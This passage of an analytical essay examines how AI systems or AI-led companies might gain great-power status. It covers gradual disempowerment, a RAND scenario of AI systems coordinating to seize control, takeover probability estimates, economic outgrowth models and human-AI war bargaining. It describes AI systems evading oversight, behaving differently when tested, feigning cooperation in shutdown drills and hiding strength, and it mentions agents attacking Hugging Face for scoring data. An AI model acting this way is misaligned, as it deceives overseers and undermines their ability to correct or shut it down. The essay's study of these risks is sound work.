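Even this overstates the developer's power, because it passes much of its revenue on to suppliers of chips and computing power, and it has no army. It would need about $5 trillion in annual revenue to reach 17 per cent of US GDP. If revenue doubled every year, that would take a little under six years, but no company has grown so fast from such a large base. Davidson and colleagues mention the possibility that a company with a monopoly on AI could grow faster than the rest of the country until it had legally bought most of the country's resources, but they leave it out of their main analysis.

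A company can have a lot of influence without an army if a government depends on its products. This issue came up in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over safety limits in the company's contract. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, says the dispute was really about who controls national security capabilities that private companies build and run, though many commentators treated it as a disagreement about ethics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asks whether companies should only supply reliable tools or also help decide how governments may use them. It also notes that the American state has an "effective monopoly on violence", which is the main objection to the idea that companies will become rival powers.

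Governments have other ways to overrule a company, such as licences and export controls. According to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, a US export-control order made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. The advisory firm mentions this only briefly, in an announcement for its discussion paper, so this is weak evidence. If the account is right, the government could cut off a leading company's best products without using force.

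States and companies can also make each other stronger. Singh and Reuel argue that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and describe four ways in which dealings between states and companies can increase or reduce their power. They acknowledge that their cases, from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, provide limited evidence. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) also predicts that companies will cooperate and compete with states rather than replace them. This seems the most likely outcome while companies' data centres are on land that states control. A close partnership between states and companies could become extremely powerful, but people would still run it.

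### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power permanently even if AI systems never plotted against them. People influence economies, cultures and states deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because none of these can work without them. The paper argues that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI systems did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests.

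In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI replaced the workers, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what companies make. Competition would speed up the change, because companies that waited for human managers to approve every decision would lose business to those that did not.

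People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and consumers buy 70 of them. Later it produces 2,000 units and consumers buy 140. Consumers now buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70 per cent to 7 per cent, and most of the rest might go to data centres, robots and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people struggle to afford basic necessities.

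Culture could change similarly. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another without relying on people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and online posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

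States, too, have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to a rentier state, whose government lives off income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Many oil states are authoritarian, but Norway has stayed democratic. It was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, which suggests that it matters whether such institutions exist before the wealth arrives.

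Trying to solve one of these problems could make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would then rely for that income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Critics reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, shareholders could replace managers who ignored them, and voters could tax AI profits or ban particular uses. Fewer people might hold power, but it would stay with humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could even gain control by handing decisions to aligned AI, since human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. It also suggests that society could deal with gradual problems as they arose, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond.

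Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Companies and governments would give most of the orders, and their aims only partly match the public's. Each could have good reason to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted the overall result. Governments often fail to deal with slow, widely shared problems for similar reasons. The critics have a good case that people could keep control, but it is less certain that people would use that control in time.

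Gradual disempowerment could also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while mines and building sites still needed many workers, those workers could still strike. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century, so this measure does not yet show people losing influence.

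### Misaligned systems as rulers

Pavel and colleagues raised the idea of AI as a geopolitical actor in 2023, and a later RAND study developed it into a full scenario. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and interviews with 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. It describes eight futures, which differ in who gains from AGI and in whether several actors develop it or one leads.

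| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: America and its allies restrict rivals' access to chips | The New '90s: the US government controls AGI directly |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2: China reaches rough parity with America | Authoritarian Advantage: AGI strengthens surveillance and central control |
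| Neither | The Wild Frontier: AGI spreads to companies, criminals and extremists | The AGI Coup: AGI systems take control |
| No one, because development stops or slows | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty, which both great powers secretly break | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China takes drastic action for fear of falling behind for good |

The AGI Coup is the only one of the eight scenarios in which AI systems are the main actor. It begins with a few wealthy companies racing to build AGI and deploying it too hastily. Companies and armies that move cautiously fall behind, so people let AI systems make more and more decisions. The systems coordinate to pursue their own goals. By the time people notice, society depends on the systems too heavily to switch them off, and a coalition of them has become the most powerful actor in the world, stronger than any major state.

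The scenario depends on four assumptions: AI systems develop goals that conflict with people's interests, human oversight fails to stop them, the systems cooperate effectively, and together they can overpower governments. Pavel and colleagues cite some evidence for the first three. Some AI systems have learned goals that their designers did not intend. Human supervisors tend to trust automated judgements, especially when they have to decide quickly. Early experiments suggest that language models can collude. Pavel and colleagues offer no comparable evidence for the fourth assumption. They call a takeover difficult to assess and do not try to explain how one would happen.

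The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also supports the first three assumptions, at least in part. But the agents were seeking information about scoring, not political power, and they could not prevent a large share of their runs from ending. Misaligned systems trying to rule would have to survive such shutdowns.

Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for their potential impact and give no probabilities. Other researchers have published estimates for AI takeover or related outcomes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

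1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks: 65 per cent.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 per cent.
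5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
6. This counts as an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential: 95 per cent.

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His original estimate depends heavily on judgements that nobody can check. Raising both of the 40 per cent figures to 60 per cent would increase it to about 12 per cent.

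Three other sources give a wide range of answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published his personal estimates in 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers the same year for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Source | What the question asked | Answer |
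|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Will there be an AI takeover? | 22% (15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems later build) |
| Grace and colleagues, first wording | Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, second wording | Will human inability to control future advanced AI cause the same outcome? | Median 10% |
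| Forecasting Research Institute | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Median 3% for AI specialists, 0.38% for superforecasters |

The two answers from the survey of AI researchers conflict. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two versions of the question, and the small probabilities they gave are probably not precise. Wording also had a large effect on the survey's forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Davidson and colleagues note that the median date ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI.

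These questions don't cover whether AI systems will hold power comparable to a major state's. Extinction could happen without any AI civilisation, for example through an engineered disease, and an AI great power might exist alongside human states for decades. The estimates show that many informed people take AI takeover seriously, but we can't convert them into a probability that an AI great power will emerge.

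### From human-held to AI-held power

A government or company could lose control of its AI systems without immediately noticing. Not understanding the systems would be an early warning, but the owner could still be in control. Most ministers do not know how a nuclear reactor works, but they can still order engineers to shut it down. They would lose control only if nobody was both able and willing to stop the reactor.

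The East India Company's directors faced a milder version of this problem. Richard Wellesley, its governor-general in India from 1798, fought expensive wars of conquest that many of the directors opposed. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, so the directors often learned of a decision too late to reverse it. Wellesley left in 1805, when a replacement arrived from London. The directors could regain control because another official was willing to take over and the company's officers obeyed him.

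Owners of AI systems would have far less time to react. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person and never stops could do about 300 days of human thinking in a day. A board that met once a month would be reviewing the results of roughly 9,000 days of thinking. The board would probably need other AI systems to explain those results. If the other systems were copies of the one under review, they might share its mistakes or its goals.

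The owners would also need to be able to replace the system and keep operating while they did so. A bank that could switch to another developer's model within a day would still have control. If switching would take a year and force the bank to close until it was done, its directors might never dare to use their legal right to replace the system. The same could happen to a country whose hospitals, power grid and army all relied on one family of models.

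A coup could leave the plotters especially weak against their own AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the subject, argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power. The plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to control them during the coup. Davidson and colleagues also warn that such a coup might succeed only until misaligned systems overthrew the plotters. Plotters who had replaced every soldier with a robot would have no human troops to defend them.

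Gradual disempowerment might leave no one in control. Kulveit and colleagues describe how society could slowly stop serving human interests even if each AI system followed its instructions. Voters and owners might be unable to reverse this, but the AI systems would not be using power for their own ends either. To form an AI civilisation, they would also need common goals and a way to pursue them together.

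Owners could run drills to test whether they had lost control. A ministry could switch off part of its AI workforce without warning and rely on its staff or another company's model for a week. The ministry would learn whether it could manage without the system and whether the system resisted. But a misaligned system that expected a better opportunity later would have good reason to cooperate during the drill.

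## Could an AI-led economy outgrow the rest of the world?

Whoever controlled an automated economy, whether people or AI systems, might be able to dominate without a coup or a war, by growing it until every other economy was small by comparison. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which focuses mainly on the United States and China and treats economic growth as a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage. He calls the piece speculative and deliberately leaves out what other countries' armies might do.

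Outgrowing the rest of the world is much harder than becoming a great power. Lind's range for great powers starts at 17 per cent of the leading state's GDP. The United States, the leading state, produces about a quarter of world output, so a great power needs about 4 per cent of world output. To outgrow everyone else, an economy would need more than half of world output, and eventually nearly all of it.

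### Why a lead might widen

Economic growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson thinks AGI could cause this, provided that robots automate physical work too. Today a country can spend extra output on machines, but it can't quickly produce more adults to work with them. An automated economy could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Davidson illustrates the result with a formula for hyperbolic growth:

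Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and t is the time in years. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table uses k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, and assumes no trade or copying between the two economies.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
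| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The smaller economy nearly doubles in 49 years, but its share of the total falls from a third to about 2 per cent.

In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can't describe a real economy for long. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies the same kind of curve in AI research. He shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Factories take time to build other factories, so this condition looks even less realistic for an economy than for software. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a fixed date.

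Davidson's argument doesn't need infinite growth. Suppose the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead, but 14 years matter more as growth speeds up:

final ratio = 2^(lead in years ÷ final doubling time in years)

If output eventually doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times as large and gives it over 99 per cent of the combined output. If growth levels off at a doubling every five years, the leader is only about 7 times as large. Davidson's argument therefore depends on very fast growth, though he thinks machines and AI labour might eventually double in weeks.

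### A newcomer with 1 per cent of world output

On this argument, the larger economy has the advantage, and an AI civilisation would start small. Suppose its economy has 1 per cent of world output and a single trading bloc has the other 99 per cent. If both have the same k, the bloc's growth rate is 99 times as high. The AI economy's share of world output can rise only if its k is more than 99 times the bloc's.

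AI-run growth would therefore have to be of a different kind, and human states would have to be unable to adopt it. The first condition could hold for a while. An AI economy that started at 1 per cent of world output and doubled every year, a rate close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, would reach 17 per cent of US GDP in a little over two years. If the rest of the world kept growing by 3 per cent a year, the AI economy would overtake it in about seven years.

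The second condition is harder to meet. If the other countries began using the same robots after three years and also doubled their output annually, the AI economy would stay at about 7 per cent of world output. That would be about 29 per cent of the US economy, a fairly typical size for a great power in Lind's data. So a short period of exclusive growth might create a great power, but world dominance would require keeping the technology from others for much longer.

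### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula treats each economy as self-contained, but real countries grow partly by trading. Davidson accepts that the relevant unit is therefore the trading bloc. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. It could then also insist on trade deals that preserved its lead, because it would do well without a deal.

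Davidson thinks a country that led in AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold as it industrialised. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up about 70 per cent of the world total, and a similar rise would give China two thirds. The comparison is generous, because Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, and Davidson's figures for that rise cover the four centuries from 1500 to 1900.

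Alliances are an easier route. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output. But his rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia total only 50.5 per cent, so losing Canada would put this group below half. A small AI economy could also join a larger bloc, but it would need its partners' permission to keep trading.

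No country makes everything it needs, which is another obstacle to doing without trade. To make its own advanced chips without imports, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows about lithography. Davidson replies that a large economy might accept the loss. If an end to trade cut every economy's output to a third of its previous level, their relative sizes would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible because output would then grow more slowly but not fall.

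His reply works only if both sides would lose about equally from a break in trade. An AI economy with data centres but no chip factories would lose far more than the countries that supplied its chips. Its suppliers would know that it could not withstand a break until it had built up its own industry.

### Whether others could copy the technology

Davidson is least certain about technological diffusion, the spread of an innovation from its originator to others by trade, copying or theft. Followers can study what already works instead of having to invent it. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology. In AI, Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time. Rivals can also train their models on the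 outputs of a model they pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

A leading country that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many of the deals that spread its technology abroad, and its own companies would lose revenue. Suppose an American AI company can earn $10 billion by helping a German manufacturer build better robots. The deal benefits both the company and, in the short run, the US economy. But Germany learns how to make the robots, which reduces America's future share of world output. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many such deals, and American companies might then lose the business to Chinese ones.

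The lost sales could be enormous because AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects companies to sell AI labour wherever these are, so most manufacturing after AGI would take place in other countries even if America had a big lead. The first self-copying robots would be spread around the world and would build the next generation in the same places. He thinks the leader could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power with AI might make that effort, as might a US-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states. Western export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction.

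Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, disputed this in an online exchange with Davidson. He argued that people leak, spy and copy at human speed, however fast the leader advances. Suppose the leader makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, and a rival's engineers need six months to take apart a new machine and learn how to build it. By then the leader has made 50 years of progress and the machine is obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, since AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know anything worth stealing.

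Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention, so copying that took six months would take less than two days. The two men were partly imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries would have slightly worse systems of their own or could pay to use the leader's.

Davidson then conceded that in a scenario like AI 2027, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having about a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much more capable. He thought German companies using Chinese AI might well be too slow to catch up. But he expected software progress to reach limits eventually. Followers would then have nearly equal AI, possibly with years of factory building still to come. Kokotajlo thought that by then the leader would already own more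 than half of the industry that mattered. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast factories could multiply while the lead lasted. In six months, industry that doubled every year would grow by about 40 per cent, which would hardly change the balance between countries, while industry that doubled every month would grow 64-fold. Only the yearly rate has much industrial data behind it, so Davidson has the better case for the first few years after AGI. Kokotajlo's position depends on much smarter AI quickly inventing machines that copy themselves far faster than anything engineers can now design.

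Existing companies could also slow the leader down. Davidson suggested that ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new chipmaking machine, because it could wait six months and deal with the leader's closest rival instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire its suppliers. Davidson replied that going around ASML would take many months, in which time rivals might catch up.

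Secrecy might even weaken the leader's own research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which improvements shared between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no single organisation's research is. A leader in that position could lose its acceleration if it stopped exchanging ideas with others.

### The danger of setting a precedent

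Davidson's last objection is that members of a winning bloc would have reason to fear one another. Suppose 100 people control equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

A bloc might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make a binding promise not to split. Davidson thinks ideology and government matter more. Countries that joined together to defend democracy might trust one another not to split later. Within a single country, the government could stop half the economy from breaking away. Copies of one AI model that shared a goal might also have little reason to fear a split, but an alliance between rival models would face the full risk.

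### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that if technology let us use all the sun's energy, output could grow about a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, unless raw materials ran short first. The economy of a country that controlled the solar system's energy would dwarf those of all other countries.

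It isn't clear how a country would get so much of space without already dominating the Earth. If the United States had 60 per cent of world output, other countries might have the means and a strong reason to claim the remaining 40 per cent of space. Davidson thinks a country that started early might still get a disproportionate share, but he leaves the question open.

For example, if two countries build self-copying factories in space, both sets double every year, and one country starts five years earlier, the earlier starter will have 32 times as many factories as the other, or 97 per cent of the total, until there is no room left. This assumes that the second country can't copy faster or interfere with the first. Nobody has yet built such a factory.

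Claiming resources in space could also make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. But if it had 90 per cent of world output at its peak and claimed the same share of the solar system, it would keep those resources after its technological lead had gone.

AI systems would be better suited to this route than people, because machines don't need air or food. Governments would also find it harder to switch off factories in space than data centres in Virginia. But the first factories would have to be launched from sites on Earth, which human states control.

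### Whether one company could do it

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help others copy its technology.

An AI-led economy would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Davidson imagines a company that automates AI research before its competitors, pulls ahead, and protects its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging rivals. The company would control nearly all the world's high-quality thinking for months or years. To produce more than half of world output, it would also need more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital before a competitor caught up.

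The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, on Davidson's estimate. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months to multiply it:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

An AI-led economy would need to double about nine times to outgrow the rest of the world. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, but nearly nine years at one a year, or slightly more if the rest of the world's capital also grows by 3 per cent a year. No company is likely to keep a monopoly on AI for that long. Davidson originally estimated that soon after AGI there would be about one doubling a year, rather than one a month.

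He later revised this and now thinks the relevant moment is just after a software intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid AI progress that comes from better software alone. During the burst, the company's AI would become far more capable than ordinary AGI, and the company would have extra time to experiment with robots before competitors caught up. The doublings could also get faster. If the doubling time started at 2.4 months and shrank continuously, halving every three doublings, the company would still finish in about nine months.

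Davidson concluded that the company's chances were better than he had first thought, but he still thought it would probably fail. In the discussion after his article, he suggested that the most plausible cases might start with a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital. To reach $400 trillion in those six months, the capital would have to double nearly 11 times, or once every 17 days on average. Meanwhile, the government would see a private company building more industry than any state, and would have strong security reasons to intervene. Even if the company succeeded, humans would hold its power until its managers lost control of their AI systems.

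### Whether growth would accelerate at all

All these routes assume that AI makes growth much faster, and most economists don't expect AGI to do that, as Davidson acknowledges. Weak links of the kind that Jones and Tonetti describe could hold back the rest of the economy for decades. Economic data don't yet show an acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

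An acceleration is most likely to start in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff used early chatbots to produce short pieces of code, which they copied by hand, and later switched to agents that write and edit whole files. Better AI can now help build the next generation, but new ideas also get harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that the outcome depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

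Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure which force is winning. They ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. In their model this happens if:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to that score. The second term must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher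 must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

The actual figure has been about 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point; at 15 per cent, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower still, but they also believe it has been rising.

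This estimate is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, because AI can speed up research without making the process self-sustaining. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and AI research has already passed it. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

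An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power that process needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. A shortage of chips for experiments might similarly limit research. Local opposition is already limiting the supply of data centres in America, where developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

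Of the distinctions Cunningham and colleagues make, the one between narrow and broad abilities matters most for world output. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose results a computer can quickly check, such as improving algorithms, writing software and proving theorems, without becoming much better at running a mine or a hospital. AI progress would then accelerate while the economy grew about as fast as before. Economic growth could still help AI progress, since higher revenue pays for more chips and data, but this feedback is slower than the feedback from AI improving algorithms inside a laboratory. A country with a large lead in narrow abilities might have excellent hackers and mathematicians but an ordinary share of world output.

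Some prominent researchers are more worried about a fast acceleration, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Their September 2026 GovAI paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. It cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and the paper argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) reports that the researchers think AI could, within two years, carry out most AI research projects that now take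 months.

The 26 per cent is a company's figure for the share of its own work that AI does, not for how much faster the work goes. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up would become very large only as the human share approached zero. According to the paper, there is preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But the paper also acknowledges that these problems, or limits on hardware, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. It warns that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state, and that even the prospect of this could start an international conflict.

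## Would human states and an AI power go to war?

If governments expected an AI economy to overtake theirs, they might attack it while they still could. But war destroys things that both sides want, so a deal could leave both better off, and most rivals settle their disputes without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders still sometimes go to war. Goldstein applies Fearon's answer, the bargaining model of war, to humans and AI systems. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war between them but doesn't give a figure.

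### Why a deal is usually possible

In the model, two sides, A and B, have a dispute over a pot of resources, such as land, electricity and chips. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, but the war destroys a share d of it. If A wins with chance p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A on average and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Each side prefers peace as long as its share of the pot is worth more than that. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share is anywhere between

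p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Political scientists call the deals that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. Suppose a group of AI systems has a 30 per cent chance of beating the human states, and war would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over. War is then worth an expected 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of the total to the AI side and 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent to humans. The AI side would accept any share above 24 per cent, and humans would let it have up to 44 per cent.

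This range is 20 percentage points wide, the same as the share that war would destroy. The two are equal whatever the odds of victory, because by avoiding war the two sides save those resources and can divide them.

The existing division may lie outside the range that both sides prefer to war. If the AI side held only 10 per cent of the pot, it could gain by threatening war. An AI power might well be in this position, since it would start with almost no property of its own. But humans would do better to give it another 14 percentage points than to fight, so the model still predicts peace.

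War breaks out only if something stops the two sides from finding a deal or trusting each other to keep it. Goldstein thinks three obstacles would be unusually large between humans and AI systems: disagreement about who would win, rapid changes in relative power, and a lack of shared limits on how to fight.

### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation above assumes that both sides agree on p. Now let p₁ be the AI side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and p₂ the humans' estimate of that same chance. The AI side demands at least p₁(1 − d), and humans offer at most 1 − (1 − p₂)(1 − d). A deal exists only if

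p₁ − p₂ ≤ d ÷ (1 − d)

With d at 0.2, the limit is 0.25. If the AI side puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent and humans put it at 20 per cent, the AI side wants at least 40 per cent of the pot and humans offer no more than 36 per cent. Both then choose war, and at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about their chances of winning and still reach a deal. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, even the largest possible disagreement, 100 percentage points, cannot rule out a deal. If war would destroy only 5 per cent, a gap of 6 percentage points is enough to rule one out. Miscalculation is therefore most dangerous when an attack seems likely to destroy little, as a plan to disable a few data centres might.

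Armies would struggle to judge an AI power by their usual methods, which are counting an enemy's soldiers and weapons and studying earlier wars. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test score into a chance of victory. Even METR's estimates of AI performance on software tasks have wide margins of error.

Goldstein also expects a different kind of fighting, in which the two sides might compete for control of computer networks instead of territory. Biological and chemical weapons would not harm software, though it might have weaknesses that no army has. Engineers cannot reliably read an AI system's plans from its weights, and systems that behave predictably in tests sometimes use surprising strategies elsewhere. AI systems may also make decisions in a fraction of a second, but it is hard to predict how much that would help them. Rendall,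 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a cyberattack could secretly weaken one side before a confrontation.

If both sides knew equally little about who would win, they might both put the odds at 50–50 and make a deal. But Goldstein gives three reasons their estimates would probably differ. AI systems may analyse evidence in quite different ways from people. Each side would have a reason to bluff. And many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, so human leaders might assume they were certain to win.

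In the example, leaders who were certain of victory would offer up to 20 per cent of the pot to avoid the losses of war. An AI side with more than a 25 per cent chance of winning would refuse that offer. In practice, these leaders might offer nothing, because they would not believe there was anyone to bargain with.

A weak AI side might bluff that it was strong to get a better deal, while one that was growing quickly might hide its strength to avoid an early attack. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A government could therefore test carefully and still underestimate its opponent.

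The AI side might make fewer mistakes about humans, since language models learn from a huge amount of writing about human armies and wars. This understanding would help prevent war only if it corrected the AI side's overconfidence, or if humans believed what the AI side told them.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides can agree on each side's odds of winning a war and still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two rounds of bargaining, each over a pot worth 1. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys 20 per cent of each pot. Humans would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 0.2 chance in the second, when the AI side makes the offer.

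If humans attack now, they can expect:

2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.28

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot in the first round. In the second, the AI side has to offer them only what they could expect from fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to them, and they attack.

A smaller shift would change their choice. The table compares the two cases.

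| | Later chance of 0.2 | Later chance of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Peace, at most | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Best choice for humans | Attack | Accept a good enough deal |

The dividing line is a later chance of 0.35.

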